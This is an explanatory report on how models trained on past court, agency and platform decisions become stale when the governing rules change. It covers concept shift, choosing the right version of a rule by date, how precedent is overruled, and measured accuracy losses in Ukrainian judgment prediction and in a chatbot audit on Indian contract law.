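# Keeping models trained on past decisions current when institutional rules change

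## What goes wrong when the rule behind past decisions changes?

A decision model is a computer model that predicts, drafts or makes an institution's decisions by learning from or consulting decisions people there made earlier. Courts, benefit agencies, insurers and online platforms hold large archives of such decisions, and the models work because new cases mostly resemble old ones. When a legislature amends a statute, a higher court overrules a precedent, an insurer revises what it covers, or a platform rewrites its content policy, the correct decision changes for some cases. Part of the archive then gives the wrong answer for new cases with the same facts. A model that learned from it may keep producing stale decisions, which follow a rule that no longer governs the case.

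Many decisions in a long archive cite law that has since changed. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) checked 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts against the statutes as they stood on 1 September 2026. In 50.7% of them, at least one cited section had changed or disappeared since the decision. For the Supreme Court, whose decisions in the sample go back to 1935, the figure was 67.1%. These percentages overstate how many decisions would come out differently today, because an amendment can change the wording without affecting the outcome. In the paper's own test set, the rule itself had changed for 428 items, and only the wording had changed for 331.

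### Three forms of decision model

A classifier takes the facts of a case and returns one of a fixed set of outcomes. Content moderation relies heavily on classifiers. For example, one model at Meta predicts whether a post is hate speech, and a separate system then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a human reviewer (Meta, 2022). Meta (2024) states that it uses every reviewer decision to train its technology.

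A language model already trained on a large body of general text can do the same job after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task. In *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Ovcharov (2026) fine-tuned four versions of a multilingual language model on Ukrainian civil and commercial judgments from a collection of 428,000. Each version reads the facts section of a judgment and predicts whether the court granted the claim, dismissed it or granted it in part.

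Other systems store the old decisions outside the model. When a new case arrives, they search the store for relevant decisions and use them to decide the case, a method called retrieval. *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2023) tests a program that argues from stored cases to a new one, using 2,000 invented applications for a welfare benefit. Agencies have begun to use decision models on real claims too, and Nevada has commissioned one to draft rulings on unemployment-benefit appeals.

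Retrieval can go wrong when a statute changes, as a Thai social insurance case shows. In the 2014 case, which Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe, an insured woman died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed the old-age lump sum. The Supreme Court refused because the statute did not list siblings among the heirs. The statute's 2015 text added them. A system that retrieved the 2014 ruling for a sister claiming today would return a case with nearly identical facts but an outcome that is wrong under the new text.

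### Why a model learns outcomes and not the rule

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that turn the facts of a case into a predicted decision, until the predictions match the recorded decisions as often as possible. Nothing makes the model use the conditions in the statute, because any other pattern that gives the same answers on the past cases scores just as well.

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, measured the difference on an invented benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. An applicant had to meet six conditions:

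- be of pension age (60 for women, 65 for men)
- have paid four of the last five contributions
- be the patient's spouse
- not be absent from the UK
- have no more than £3,000 in capital
- live within 50 miles of the hospital if the spouse was an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if an out-patient

Small neural networks trained on 2,400 made-up cases decided about 99% of new cases correctly. In a harder test, applicants met every condition except possibly one, so the correct decision depended on that condition alone. The networks scored between 50% and 53% when that condition was age, and 50%, the same as chance, when it was distance.

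Ineligible applicants in the training set failed an average of 4.1 of the six conditions, so a model could ignore some conditions and still identify nearly all of these applicants. Checking only four of the six was enough to classify 98.95% of cases correctly. If the legislature then raised the pension age, there would be little to correct in these networks, because they had hardly learned an age limit.

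Networks can do better with different training data. When Steging and colleagues trained them on 50,000 cases in which every ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition, the simplest network scored 98.5% on the age test and 97.2% on the distance test. On a formal version of Dutch tort law with only 1,024 possible cases, two of the three network designs scored 100% after training on data that covered every case. But an agency cannot control how many conditions its applicants fail, and it rarely has an example of every possible case.

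Real judgments offer another kind of shortcut, because judges write them after reaching the outcome, so their wording can give it away. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,158 claims before the UK Employment Tribunal. It scored models by macro-F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms and counts every class of outcome equally, however rare. A model that used 5,000 three-word phrases scored 62.3. A model restricted to the 200 phrases that seemed to give the result away, such as "claimant failed to", still scored 56.1. The list of giveaway phrases was rough, since a law professor who checked a sample agreed with it only 53% of the time. A model retrained without those phrases scored 61.6, so the rest of the text was also highly informative. After a rule change, new judgments contain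 phrases that reveal the outcome under the new rule, so a model that relies on such phrases could look up to date when tested on published judgments and still apply the old rule to a fresh claim.

Even general-purpose language models, which are trained on statutes as well as cases, can fail when a rule changes. One obstacle is the knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contains nothing. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) examines on human rights cases, the cutoff is 31 August 2025, so without outside help the model cannot apply an amendment that a parliament passed after that day.

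Models can also misapply a rule that changed before their training cutoff. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three public chatbots on 60 contract-law scenarios. Ten of them concerned a 2018 Indian amendment that made specific performance, a court order to carry out the contract, the presumptive remedy. Before that, judges had discretion over whether to grant it. ChatGPT got seven of the ten right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five, compared with scores of 80% to 100% on long-settled topics such as offer and acceptance. Perplexity searches the live web, so it could have found the newer law. The researchers suspect that the older judgments outweigh the amendment because there are so many of them. That is plausible, but ten questions are very few, the researchers could not see inside the systems, and Indian courts have been inconsistent about whether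 the amendment applies to older contracts.

### The housing grant

A rule change also defeats a model that has learned the old rule perfectly. An invented example makes this easy to see. An agency gives a housing grant to households with a monthly income below 2,000. On 1 July the limit falls to 1,700. Ten per cent of applicants have incomes between the two limits. The agency holds 100,000 old decisions and makes 20,000 new ones a year. Its model reproduces the old rule without a single error, and nobody updates it. (Real statutes also set effective dates and transitional rules for pending applications; here the new limit simply applies to every decision from 1 July.)

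| Monthly income | Correct before 1 July | Correct from 1 July | Old model's output | Result from 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,700 | Grant | Grant | Grant | Right |
| 1,700 to just under 2,000 | Grant | Refuse | Grant | Wrong |
| 2,000 or more | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Right |

The households in the middle row are the affected cases, those for which the correct decision differs between the old rule and the new one. The rest are unaffected cases. If past applicants had the same spread of incomes as present ones, about 10,000 of the 100,000 archived decisions are wrong under the new rule. The model will also get about 2,000 new decisions wrong each year, or about 170 a month, and every error will be a grant to a household that no longer qualifies. If the limit had gone up instead, every error would have been a wrongful refusal.

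Statisticians describe the change with two probability distributions. Let X be the facts of a case, here the income, and Y the correct decision. P(X) is the distribution of cases that arrive, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each decision given the facts. Together they determine how often each combination of facts and correct decision occurs, because P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) × P(X).

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that the correct decision for the same facts is now different. For a household earning 1,850, the probability that "grant" is correct drops from 1 to 0 on 1 July. Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. If a factory closes and many more poor households apply, the agency sees a different mix of cases but should decide each as before.

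Terms vary between authors. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, call a change in P(Y|X) "class drift". Their example is a change in tax law, since it alters which taxpayers count as compliant. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) lists "real concept drift" as the classical name for such a change and "virtual concept drift" for a change in P(X).

Many institutions monitor incoming data for signs of trouble, which is easy because it doesn't require knowing the correct decisions. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) points out that monitors of this kind track P(X). Tracking P(Y|X) directly requires cases whose correct decisions are known. In the housing example, applicants' incomes look the same in July as in June, so a monitor that tracks incomes raises no alarm.

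### How a rule change differs from ordinary drift

Engineers use "drift" for any gradual or sudden mismatch between a model and the world it works in. Stanford HAI's *What is Model Drift?* gives the example of a fraud detector that performs poorly after the pandemic because shopping habits have changed. Nobody announced that change, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) defines drift as change over time in the target's statistics "in unforeseen ways". Standard methods therefore detect a change only after errors or unusual data have accumulated.

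An institution usually knows about a rule change beforehand. The new text is public and dated, and a reader can often work out which cases it affects. Lamaakal (2026), in *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, calls the resulting change "rule-induced concept shift" and argues that waiting for prediction failures ignores information the institution already has. He formally defines the affected records as those for which the old and new rules produce different outcomes. When a threshold for suspicious payments moves from 5,000 to 3,000, only the payments between the two amounts need another look.

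Meta's rewrite of its hate speech policy on 7 January 2025 also changed the rule for only some posts. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) records that the new text expressly allows allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation. The policy still banned blackface and Holocaust denial (Fortune, 2025). A classifier trained on earlier removals would still classify Holocaust denial correctly, but it would wrongly flag the newly permitted posts. Webb and colleagues call a change limited to part of the possible cases "subconcept drift".

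The change can also be abrupt. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines an abrupt drift as one that starts and ends at the same point, and a gradual drift as one in which the old and new patterns coexist for a time. The housing limit changes overnight, but learning from new decisions takes much longer, because on 1 July the archive contains no decisions made under the new rule. Meta describes training its technology and its reviewers as "a gradual and iterative process", partly because its policies keep changing.

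Some rule changes are less clear-cut. When a court overrules a precedent, lawyers may argue for years about how far the new ruling reaches. Lamaakal sets aside a class of ambiguous records for which the new rule gives no automatic answer and a person has to judge. Rule changes also happen alongside other changes in an institution. *Temporal Decay of Co-Citation Predictability* (2026) attributes the decline of a Ukrainian statute-search system to new legislation, a slow change in the contexts in which courts cite each article, and a growing variety of cases. Attributing a drop in accuracy over several years to a rule change therefore requires further analysis.

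### Why overall accuracy hides a stale rule

From 1 July the housing model is right on 90% of all applications, because it gets every unaffected case right and every affected case wrong. Many institutions would be content with that score, but it doesn't show that the errors all fall on one group of households for one reason. The smaller the affected group, the higher the stale model's overall score. If only 1% of applicants had fallen between the two limits, it would score 99%.

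Macro-F1 does not solve this. Suppose half of all applicants earn less than 1,700, a tenth fall between the limits and the remaining 40% earn 2,000 or more. The stale model's F1 is then about 91 for grants and 89 for refusals, so its macro-F1 is 90. Macro-F1 corrects for rare outcomes, but the affected households are part of the refusals rather than a separate outcome.

Lamaakal found a similar pattern with less tidy models. He wrote changing rules for four datasets of payments, census records, network traffic and scientific papers, then compared a model left alone after each change with one retrained on fully corrected records. The untouched model still averaged 82.7% accuracy, against 92.8% for the retrained one. The changes affected about 10.8% of the records, so the ten-point loss is about what you would expect if the old model got nearly all of those wrong. The rules were artificial,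 but the same arithmetic would apply to real ones.

A stale model's overall accuracy can rise without the model being corrected. Once households learn of the new limit, those earning 1,800 may stop applying. If half of the affected group stops applying, the model's accuracy rises from 90% to nearly 95%.

Testing on the archive is even worse. Suppose the agency follows common practice and sets aside some of its 100,000 old decisions as a test set, but forgets to correct them for the new limit. The stale model scores 100% on that test, while a model that applies the new limit correctly scores 90%. If the agency picked the model with the higher score, it would keep the wrong one.

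## Which version of a rule governs a given case?

An agency that always applies the newest text of a rule to avoid stale decisions will make other errors, because courts and agencies still decide disputes about events that happened under older rules. A court that hears a case in 2026 about a contract from 2019 may need the 2019 text. To pick the right version, a person or a decision model needs several dates and the legal question the case raises.

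### Four dates

- The enactment date is the day the legislature adopts the rule.
- The effective date is the day from which the rule applies.
- The date of the facts is when the events in the case happened.
- The date of the decision is when the court or agency rules on them.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives an example from German tenancy law. On 10 February 2025 a tenant receives notice to leave. He cannot find another home, so ten days later he emails the landlord to object on grounds of hardship. The landlord replies that an objection is valid only in a letter signed by hand.

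The tenant's objection is valid because an email meets the current requirements of section 574b of the Civil Code. Since 1 January 2025 the section has required only "text form", a readable statement on a durable medium that names the sender. Until the end of 2024 it required an objection in writing, which in German law means a handwritten signature, so the landlord would have been right under the old version.

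The amendment replaced one word and was part of a long act meant to cut paperwork. Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, adopted the act on 26 September 2024, according to the Bundesrat's *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024). The official gazette published it on 29 October, and most of its provisions took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024). For about nine weeks, the new text was public but the old one still applied. A tenant's objection sent by email in November 2024 would have been invalid because of its form, and a system that switched rules on the day of publication would have decided that case wrongly.

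The date a rule comes into force may not be enough to determine which events it covers. The same act changed what companies must publish before a shareholder meeting. That change came into force on 1 November 2024, but it covers only meetings that companies called from 1 February 2025. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) note in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* that LegalRuleML, a format for writing legal rules so that computers can process them, has separate entries for in-force, efficacy and application times. Roughly, these are when the rule is part of the law, when it can produce legal effects, and when the events it covers take place.

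### One blood test, three questions

Prior and colleagues' second example has to be decided under the older text of the rule. On 3 March 2017, police stop a driver who smells of alcohol and slurs his speech. An officer orders a blood sample without asking a judge, although one is on duty. At that time, only a judge could order a blood sample under Section 81a of the Code of Criminal Procedure, unless delay would endanger the evidence, so the officer's order was unlawful. An exception for drink-driving cases took effect on 24 August 2017, and anyone who applied today's text would wrongly call the order lawful.

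That settles whether the officer could give the order in March 2017, but not whether a trial court may use the result. German courts have decided that second question under the new text. *Geltung des Rückwirkungsverbots bei Verfahrensverstößen*, by Putzke and Putzke, discusses a woman who drove a van in December 2016 with a blood alcohol concentration of 1.26 parts per thousand. She kept pulling her arm away because she feared needles, so her consent was doubtful, and neither a judge nor a prosecutor had ordered the test. She argued on appeal that the court could not use the result. The Higher Regional Court in Rostock rejected her appeal in November 2017 because new procedural rules apply at once to pending cases unless the legislature provides otherwise. IWW's *Wegfall des Richtervorbehalts* lists two more German courts that took the same view.

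German law forbids retroactive punishment, but the ban covers only whether an act was a crime, and drink-driving was already a crime in 2016. Putzke and Putzke support the ruling on that ground but concede that there are good arguments against it. The police need legal authority before they take someone's blood, and applying the later rule comes close to repairing a violation after the fact.

The officer's own liability is a third question. In April 2017 a policeman ordered a blood test on a driver who admitted having smoked cannabis, without first trying to reach a judge. The driver accused him of causing bodily harm. German criminal law normally applies the law in force at the time of the act (CJAD's *Non-retroactivity*), but if that law changes before the decision, the accused gets the mildest version. A court in Bamberg therefore applied the August 2017 rule, under which the officer had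 done nothing wrong. The driver objected that the state could escape liability by legalising its violations afterwards. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up his complaint and found nothing arbitrary in the result (BVerfG's *2 BvR 2630/18* (2019)).

| Question in 2018 about a police-ordered test from spring 2017 | Governing version | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Was the order lawful when the officer gave it? | Old | No |
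| Can a trial court use the result? | New | Yes |
| Can the state punish the officer for bodily harm? | New, because it is milder | No |

A system that chose the version by the date of the facts could get the second and third questions wrong, while one that used the date of the decision would get the first wrong.

### Transitional clauses and reviews of old decisions

A prospective change affects only what happens after its effective date, whereas a retroactive one alters the legal consequences of earlier events. Legal theorists also distinguish abrogation, which ends a rule for the future, from annulment, which removes it as though it had never applied. If a rule is abrogated, the archived decisions that applied it were still right when officials made them, but an annulment can make those decisions wrong from the start.

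One act can contain several kinds of change. The German paperwork act, published in October 2024, backdated one pension provision to 1 January 2024 and delayed others until as late as 2030. It also has a transitional clause, which determines whether the old or new rules apply to each case already under way. The clause covers commercial leases for longer than a year, which used to require written form and counted as open-ended without it. The new rule requires only text form.

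A ten-year office lease agreed by email in 2023 remained subject to the old written form requirement through 1 January 2026, so until then it counted as open-ended. If the parties agreed to change the lease in March 2025, the new rule, which accepts text form, applied from that moment. Gleiss Lutz's *End to the written form requirement for commercial leases* (2026) explains that text form has also been enough for unchanged older leases since the transitional clause expired. A decision model therefore needs to know when the lease began, whether the parties later changed it, and which date the dispute concerns. The same act also changed the rule on tenants' hardship objections, but without a transitional clause.

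Benefit decisions also raise a problem because many run for months or years. Under Germany's general rule for social benefits, reproduced in guidance from the Bundesagentur für Arbeit, the country's employment agency, the agency must lift a continuing decision for the future if the facts or law behind it change materially. In some situations it should lift the decision from the date of the change. Suppose the invented housing grant from the previous section were a monthly payment under this rule. A household with an income of 1,850 that won the grant in March would be entitled to it through June but not from July. Marking the whole March decision "wrong" would mislabel four months of correct payments.

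Agencies also reopen decisions that were wrong from the beginning, for instance because a court finds that officials had misread the statute. Under the German provision in the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's guidance, back payments can start no earlier than four years before the beginning of the year in which the agency withdraws the old decision. If the agency withdraws a refusal in November 2026 on its own initiative, it pays from 1 January 2022 at the earliest. The archive may therefore hold wrong refusals from 2018 that no longer lead to any payment for that year.

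### How precedent changes

Courts also change rules by deciding cases. In common law countries such as England, an earlier decision, or precedent, can bind later courts. Its force can change in several ways:

- **Overruling:** a court with the power to do so decides against the precedent, which then stops binding later courts.
- **Distinguishing:** a court leaves the precedent in place but finds that the new case differs from it in a way that matters.
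- **Narrowing:** a court keeps the precedent but reads it as covering fewer situations than before.
- **Ignorance of binding authority:** a court decides against a precedent it had to follow. Lawyers call such a decision *per incuriam*, and it loses some or all of its own force.

Precedent rarely has an effective date as clear as a statute's. When a court overrules an old case, it usually applies the new interpretation to the dispute before it, even though the events in that dispute predate the ruling.

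*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) describes a formal test for when a court can distinguish a precedent. The test lists the facts that favour each side. A court must reach the same outcome as the precedent if the new case has every fact that favoured the winner and no extra fact that favours the side that lost. Suppose a company won a trade secrets case because it had taken security measures, although it had also disclosed the secret to outsiders and rivals could reverse-engineer the product. If a later case has the same facts, except that the defendant also deceived the company, the company must win again. If the later company took no security measures, the court can distinguish the precedent.

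### How one overruling revives an earlier case

Di Florio and colleagues want to check whether a classifier's predicted outcome respects precedent. Their modal logic, a formal language for describing how cases relate to each other, records each case's outcome, its court, its order in time and which earlier cases are relevant. A label such as "overruled" follows from the other cases, so the logic doesn't store it.

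The courts in the model are based on those of England and Wales. Higher courts bind lower ones and can overrule them. The Supreme Court can also overrule itself, while the Court of Appeal and the High Court must follow their own earlier decisions. County Court decisions do not bind any court.

In the main example, the High Court faces a new case with six relevant predecessors. Four went to the plaintiff and two to the defendant, so a model that followed the majority would choose the plaintiff. The logic reaches the opposite result:

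1. Two of the six, one for each side, come from County Courts and bind nobody.
2. A Supreme Court decision for the defendant overruled an earlier Supreme Court decision for the plaintiff, so the earlier one drops out.
3. A lower court later decided for the plaintiff against that Supreme Court ruling. It had no authority to do so, and its decision drops out as *per incuriam*.
4. One decision for each side remains. The most recent decision of the highest court prevails, and the defendant wins.

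If the Supreme Court ruling for the defendant were missing from the record, the two plaintiff cases from steps 2 and 3 would count again, and the plaintiff would win.

A case can also regain its force as precedent when another court overrules the decision that stood against it. The following example illustrates the logic's pattern for this with invented dates. In 2012 the Court of Appeal decides for a plaintiff. In 2016 the Supreme Court decides a similar case for the defendant. In 2019 the High Court also decides for a defendant, and in 2026 it faces a new case for which only the 2019 decision is relevant. In this example, a database of precedents lacks the 2016 ruling.

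1. The 2019 decision is earlier and relevant, and it comes from a court that binds itself. It could therefore bind the High Court in 2026.
2. But it contradicts the 2012 decision of a higher court. The database marks it *per incuriam* and stops using it.
3. Someone adds the missing 2016 ruling, which overruled the 2012 decision.
4. By 2019, then, the 2012 decision no longer bound anyone. The High Court had defied no valid precedent, and its 2019 decision binds again.

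If the database's owner only deletes the 2012 case, the 2019 case keeps its outdated mark and the new case seems to have no precedent. If the Supreme Court had ruled in 2021 instead of 2016, the 2019 decision would have stayed *per incuriam*, because the High Court would still have had to follow the Court of Appeal in 2019.

A precedent also revives if the decision that seemed to overrule it was *per incuriam*. For example, if the Court of Appeal overrules a High Court case but ignores a binding Supreme Court ruling, the High Court case regains its force. Deleting the Court of Appeal's decision would still be a mistake, because lower courts must follow a higher court even when it has decided *per incuriam*. *When Precedents Clash* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, also assumes this. By contrast, if the Supreme Court legitimately overrules case A in case B, and later overrules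 B in case C, then in this logic A stays overruled and C supplies the rule.

A case library would therefore have to recompute the status of connected cases whenever a new ruling arrives. The logic shows how to do this for overruling and *per incuriam* decisions. But it takes relevance as given, so someone still has to record when a court distinguishes or narrows a precedent. The logic is also purely theoretical, and Di Florio and colleagues do not test it on real case law.

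### Too late and too early

After a rule changes, a system can make two kinds of error. It may apply the old rule to events that the new one governs, as it would if it rejected the tenant's email of February 2025. Prior and colleagues call this "post-cutoff staleness" when a language model relies on a provision that changed after its training data ended. The system may also apply the new rule to events that the old one still governs, as it would if it approved the police order of March 2017. Prior and colleagues call a model's preference for newer provisions in such cases "recency bias", and their 312 test questions cover both errors.

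Fixing the first error can cause the second. Suppose the housing agency retrains its model only on decisions made under the new limit of 1,700. The model now correctly refuses new applicants who earn 1,850. In September, a household with that income appeals against a refusal from June, when the limit was 2,000. The appeal panel judges June decisions by the June limit, so the household should get its grant, but the retrained model would refuse it again.

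## How much accuracy do models lose after the rules change?

In the housing example, every error came from one new income limit. Researchers can rarely isolate the effect of a rule change so clearly in real archives. They usually train a model on decisions from one period, test it on a later period and report the drop in accuracy. That drop combines the effect of new rules with the effects of everything else that changed between the two periods.

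### Three periods of Ukrainian judgments

Ovcharov divided his 428,000 civil and commercial judgments into three periods: 2008–2013, before the war; 2014–2021, beginning with the annexation of Crimea; and 2022–2026, the years of the full-scale invasion. He trained models on the earliest 80% of each period and tested them on the latest 10%. All four models are versions of the multilingual model XLM-R. Two are the standard XLM-R Base, with 278 million weights, and XLM-R Large, with 560 million. The other two, Legal-XLM-R Base and Legal-XLM-R Large, have the same sizes but were pretrained on a large collection of legal texts.

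Each model trained on one period at a time and then faced the tests from all three. These are the macro-F1 scores of the two general models, averaged over three training runs:

| Model | Trained on | Tested on 2008–2013 | Tested on 2014–2021 | Tested on 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R Base | 2008–2013 | 67.2 | 55.2 | 46.9 |
| XLM-R Base | 2014–2021 | 69.2 | 64.1 | 48.4 |
| XLM-R Base | 2022–2026 | 69.3 | 65.6 | 60.3 |
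| XLM-R Large | 2008–2013 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 41.0 |
| XLM-R Large | 2014–2021 | 73.2 | 66.4 | 51.4 |
| XLM-R Large | 2022–2026 | 68.6 | 64.3 | 59.1 |

XLM-R Base, trained on the oldest judgments, scores 67.2 on judgments from the same period and 46.9 on the newest, a loss of 20.3 points. XLM-R Large loses 27.2 points. Random guessing among the three outcomes would score about 33.

More recent training data did not always help much. XLM-R Base scored only 1.5 points higher on the newest judgments when trained on the middle period, which ended just before the newest one began, than when trained on the oldest. For XLM-R Large, the difference was 10.4 points.

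### Old training data or a harder test?

The reported losses compare scores on two different tests, and the newest test is harder for everyone. Even XLM-R Base trained on judgments from 2022 onwards scores only 60.3 on it. The loss therefore has two parts:

reported loss = (old model on old cases − new model on new cases) + (new model on new cases − old model on new cases)

For XLM-R Base, the total drop is 20.3 points, or (67.2 − 60.3) + (60.3 − 46.9) = 6.9 + 13.4. The first difference, 6.9 points, estimates how much harder the newest period is. The second, 13.4 points, compares two models on the same test, so it estimates how much of the drop comes from old training data.

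| Model | Reported loss | Harder period | Old training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R Base | 20.3 | 6.9 | 13.4 |
| XLM-R Large | 27.2 | 9.1 | 18.1 |
| Legal-XLM-R Base | 11.2 | −7.2 | 18.4 |
| Legal-XLM-R Large | 12.2 | −2.0 | 14.2 |

About two thirds of the reported loss for the general models comes from old training data. The legal models' reported losses are small mainly because they scored so low on the oldest period to begin with (49.1 for the Base version, with large swings between runs). Ovcharov suggests that legal pretraining captures patterns that last longer, but the legal models fall behind a freshly trained model of the same type by about as much as the general models do.

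These figures are approximate. Ovcharov reports two sets of scores for models tested on the same period they were trained on, and the sets differ by up to 3.1 points. A pattern-matching program extracted the outcomes from the judgments, and its errors may vary from period to period. Dismissals also made up a smaller share of the oldest judgments, 28,000 of 128,000, compared with a third in the later periods. XLM-R Base, trained on the oldest judgments, lost the most on dismissals, 21.8 points. Ovcharov attributes this to new grounds for dismissal under martial law, but training on fewer dismissals might have lowered the model's score on them anyway.

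### A word-count model beat all four

A much simpler method, TF-IDF, did better than any of the neural models. It represents a document by its words, giving the most weight to words that are frequent in that document and rare in others. When trained and tested within the same period, it scored 86.5 in the oldest period, 83.7 in the middle one and 69.3 in the newest. It beat the best XLM-R model by about 18 points in the oldest period and by at least 9 in the newest.

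XLM-R could process only 512 tokens, or word pieces, of each case, and it splits a Ukrainian legal term into three to five of them, so its input often covered only the opening of the facts. The word-count model used the full text. Ovcharov thinks that model also learned from phrases that reveal the outcome, the same shortcut as in the UK employment tribunal study.

In earlier work by Ovcharov, word-count models lost 27.9 points between the oldest and newest periods. If that loss starts from 86.5, a word-count model trained on the oldest period scored 58.6 on the newest judgments, almost as much as XLM-R Base trained on those years. Splitting the loss as before would attribute 17.2 points to the newest period being harder and 10.7 to old training data.

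In Ovcharov's own results, replacing XLM-R with a word-count baseline gains between 9 and 19 points, roughly as much as replacing old training data with new. This contradicts his conclusion that when a model was trained matters more than which model an institution chooses.

### War, reform and a different mix of cases

None of these losses measures the effect of a single rule change. Between 2008 and 2026 Ukraine lost courts in occupied territory, reformed its judiciary and changed procedural deadlines under martial law. The kinds of cases people brought to court also changed. New crimes such as collaboration with the enemy, which Ovcharov lists among the causes, can hardly explain results from civil and commercial cases.

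*Temporal Decay of Co-Citation Predictability*, by the same author, tests how well one can predict a statute article cited in a court decision from the other articles cited there, on a scale where 1 means the right article always ranks first. In civil law the score fell from 0.35 to 0.15, which coincided with the judicial reform of 2017. In criminal procedure it stayed near 0.40, a difference that a single figure for "legal drift" would hide.

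Foreign data did not make up for missing recent data. When Ovcharov trained XLM-R Base on Swiss judgments before the oldest Ukrainian ones, its score on the newest period rose from 46.9 to 50.1, but this was still ten points below the score of a freshly trained model. He takes this as evidence that drift is an "intrinsic property of legal language evolution". A simpler explanation is that Swiss judgments contain no information about what changed in Ukraine.

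Accuracy also drops over time at a court that has had no such upheaval. In *PILOT*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024) used BERT, an older language model, to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a state had violated. They measured micro-F1, which pools all predictions so that common outcomes count most. BERT scored 79.6 when cases from all years were split at random between training and test sets, and 67.7 when it was trained on earlier cases and tested on later ones. But its score on the training cases also fell, from 79.8 to 73.7, so about half of the 11.9-point drop may not be due to the model ageing.

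### Is legal language "additive"?

Models trained on the newest Ukrainian judgments did as well on the oldest cases as models trained on those cases. XLM-R Base scored 69.3 with the newest training data and 67.2 with the oldest, and XLM-R Large scored 68.6 and 68.2. Ovcharov attributes this to legal language being additive. New statutes and concepts join the existing ones, so recent judgments still contain most of the older law, while old judgments contain none of the newer law.

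The asymmetry between the old and new models is real in these data but about half as large as reported. For XLM-R Base, Ovcharov compares the old model's loss of 20.3 points on new cases with the new model's gain of 9.0 points on old cases and reports an asymmetry of 29.3 points. But the new model gains because the old cases are an easier test. Comparing both models on the same tests reduces the asymmetry to 15.5 points for XLM-R Base, and from 36.8 to 18.5 points for XLM-R Large.

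The explanation is plausible for vocabulary but much weaker for rules, because many amendments replace a rule instead of adding one. Nobody can apply both a limit of 1,700 and a limit of 2,000 to the same application. An overall score might not show this conflict, since errors on a small share of old cases would be hard to distinguish from the variation between training runs.

Two other results fit the additive account poorly. If new judgments contained all the older law, a model trained on the newest data should do at least as well on old cases as one trained on data from the middle period. XLM-R Large did worse on old cases when trained on the newest data, scoring 68.6 against 73.2. In the *Temporal Decay of Co-Citation Predictability* data, the score for a fixed set of articles fell from 0.43 to 0.29, so courts also changed how they used existing provisions.

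### Training on the periods in sequence

Ovcharov also trained models on all three periods in sequence, once in date order and once in reverse. Training this way risks catastrophic forgetting, in which later training overwrites what a model learned earlier. The arrows in the table go from the score after the first training stage to the score after the last.

| Model | Order | Oldest cases | Newest cases | Runs |
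|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R Base | Oldest first | 65.0 → 71.2 | 43.2 → 59.7 | 2 |
| XLM-R Large | Oldest first | 70.1 → 71.9 | 41.6 → 60.6 | 2 |
| Legal-XLM-R Large | Oldest first | 49.2 → 43.6 | 40.4 → 57.2 | 2 |
| XLM-R Base | Newest first | 69.0 → 68.4 | 59.5 → 45.2 | 1 |
| XLM-R Large | Newest first | 70.4 → 73.8 | 62.1 → 49.9 | 1 |

Training on cases in date order, as the earlier ChronosLex project also did, raised the two general models' scores on the newest cases by 16.5 and 19.0 points without lowering their scores on the oldest. Training in reverse order lowered their scores on the newest cases by 14.3 and 12.2 points. The legal model's scores on the oldest cases fell even when it was trained in date order.

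On new cases, though, training in three stages had no clear advantage over training on the newest judgments alone. XLM-R Base scored 59.7 after all three stages and 60.3 after training on only the newest judgments. The corresponding scores for XLM-R Large were 60.6 and 59.1. The models trained in three stages did better on old cases, which matters for disputes that the old law still governs, but they had also seen nearly three times as many judgments.

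Ovcharov reports that XLM-R Large trained on the periods in sequence averages 66.5 across the three tests, 2.8 points above the best model trained on a single period. But this comparison leaves out XLM-R Base trained on the newest period, which averages 65.1 in his table. Including it cuts the advantage to 1.4 points, based on only two runs.

### Ten questions about an Indian amendment

The three general-purpose chatbots in John and colleagues' audit have learned from statutes as well as judgments, unlike the Ukrainian models, but they too were less accurate on law that had changed. Each answered between five and seven of the ten questions about India's 2018 amendment correctly. On the other 50 questions, which covered settled contract law, ChatGPT scored 92%, Perplexity 80% and Meta AI 72%.

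The gap is about 20 points for each system, but it is based on very few answers. On the ten questions about damages and contract terms, where the law had not recently changed, the three systems scored 80%, 70% and 60%, which is one more correct answer each than on the amendment. ChatGPT made seven errors across the 60 questions, three of them on the amendment. If those errors had fallen at random, at least three would have been among the ten amendment questions about 8% of the time.

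The cause of the errors is also uncertain, because a model can get a new rule wrong without following the old one. One question asked whether a buyer who had given the seller no notice could hire someone else and recover the cost. The amended act requires at least 30 days' written notice. Perplexity invented a seven-day period, which doesn't show whether old judgments outweigh the amendment. Another question depended on whether the amendment covered older contracts. The Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that it did not, but withdrew that ruling in 2024. Meta AI treated the matter as settled and rated its confidence 10 out of 10.

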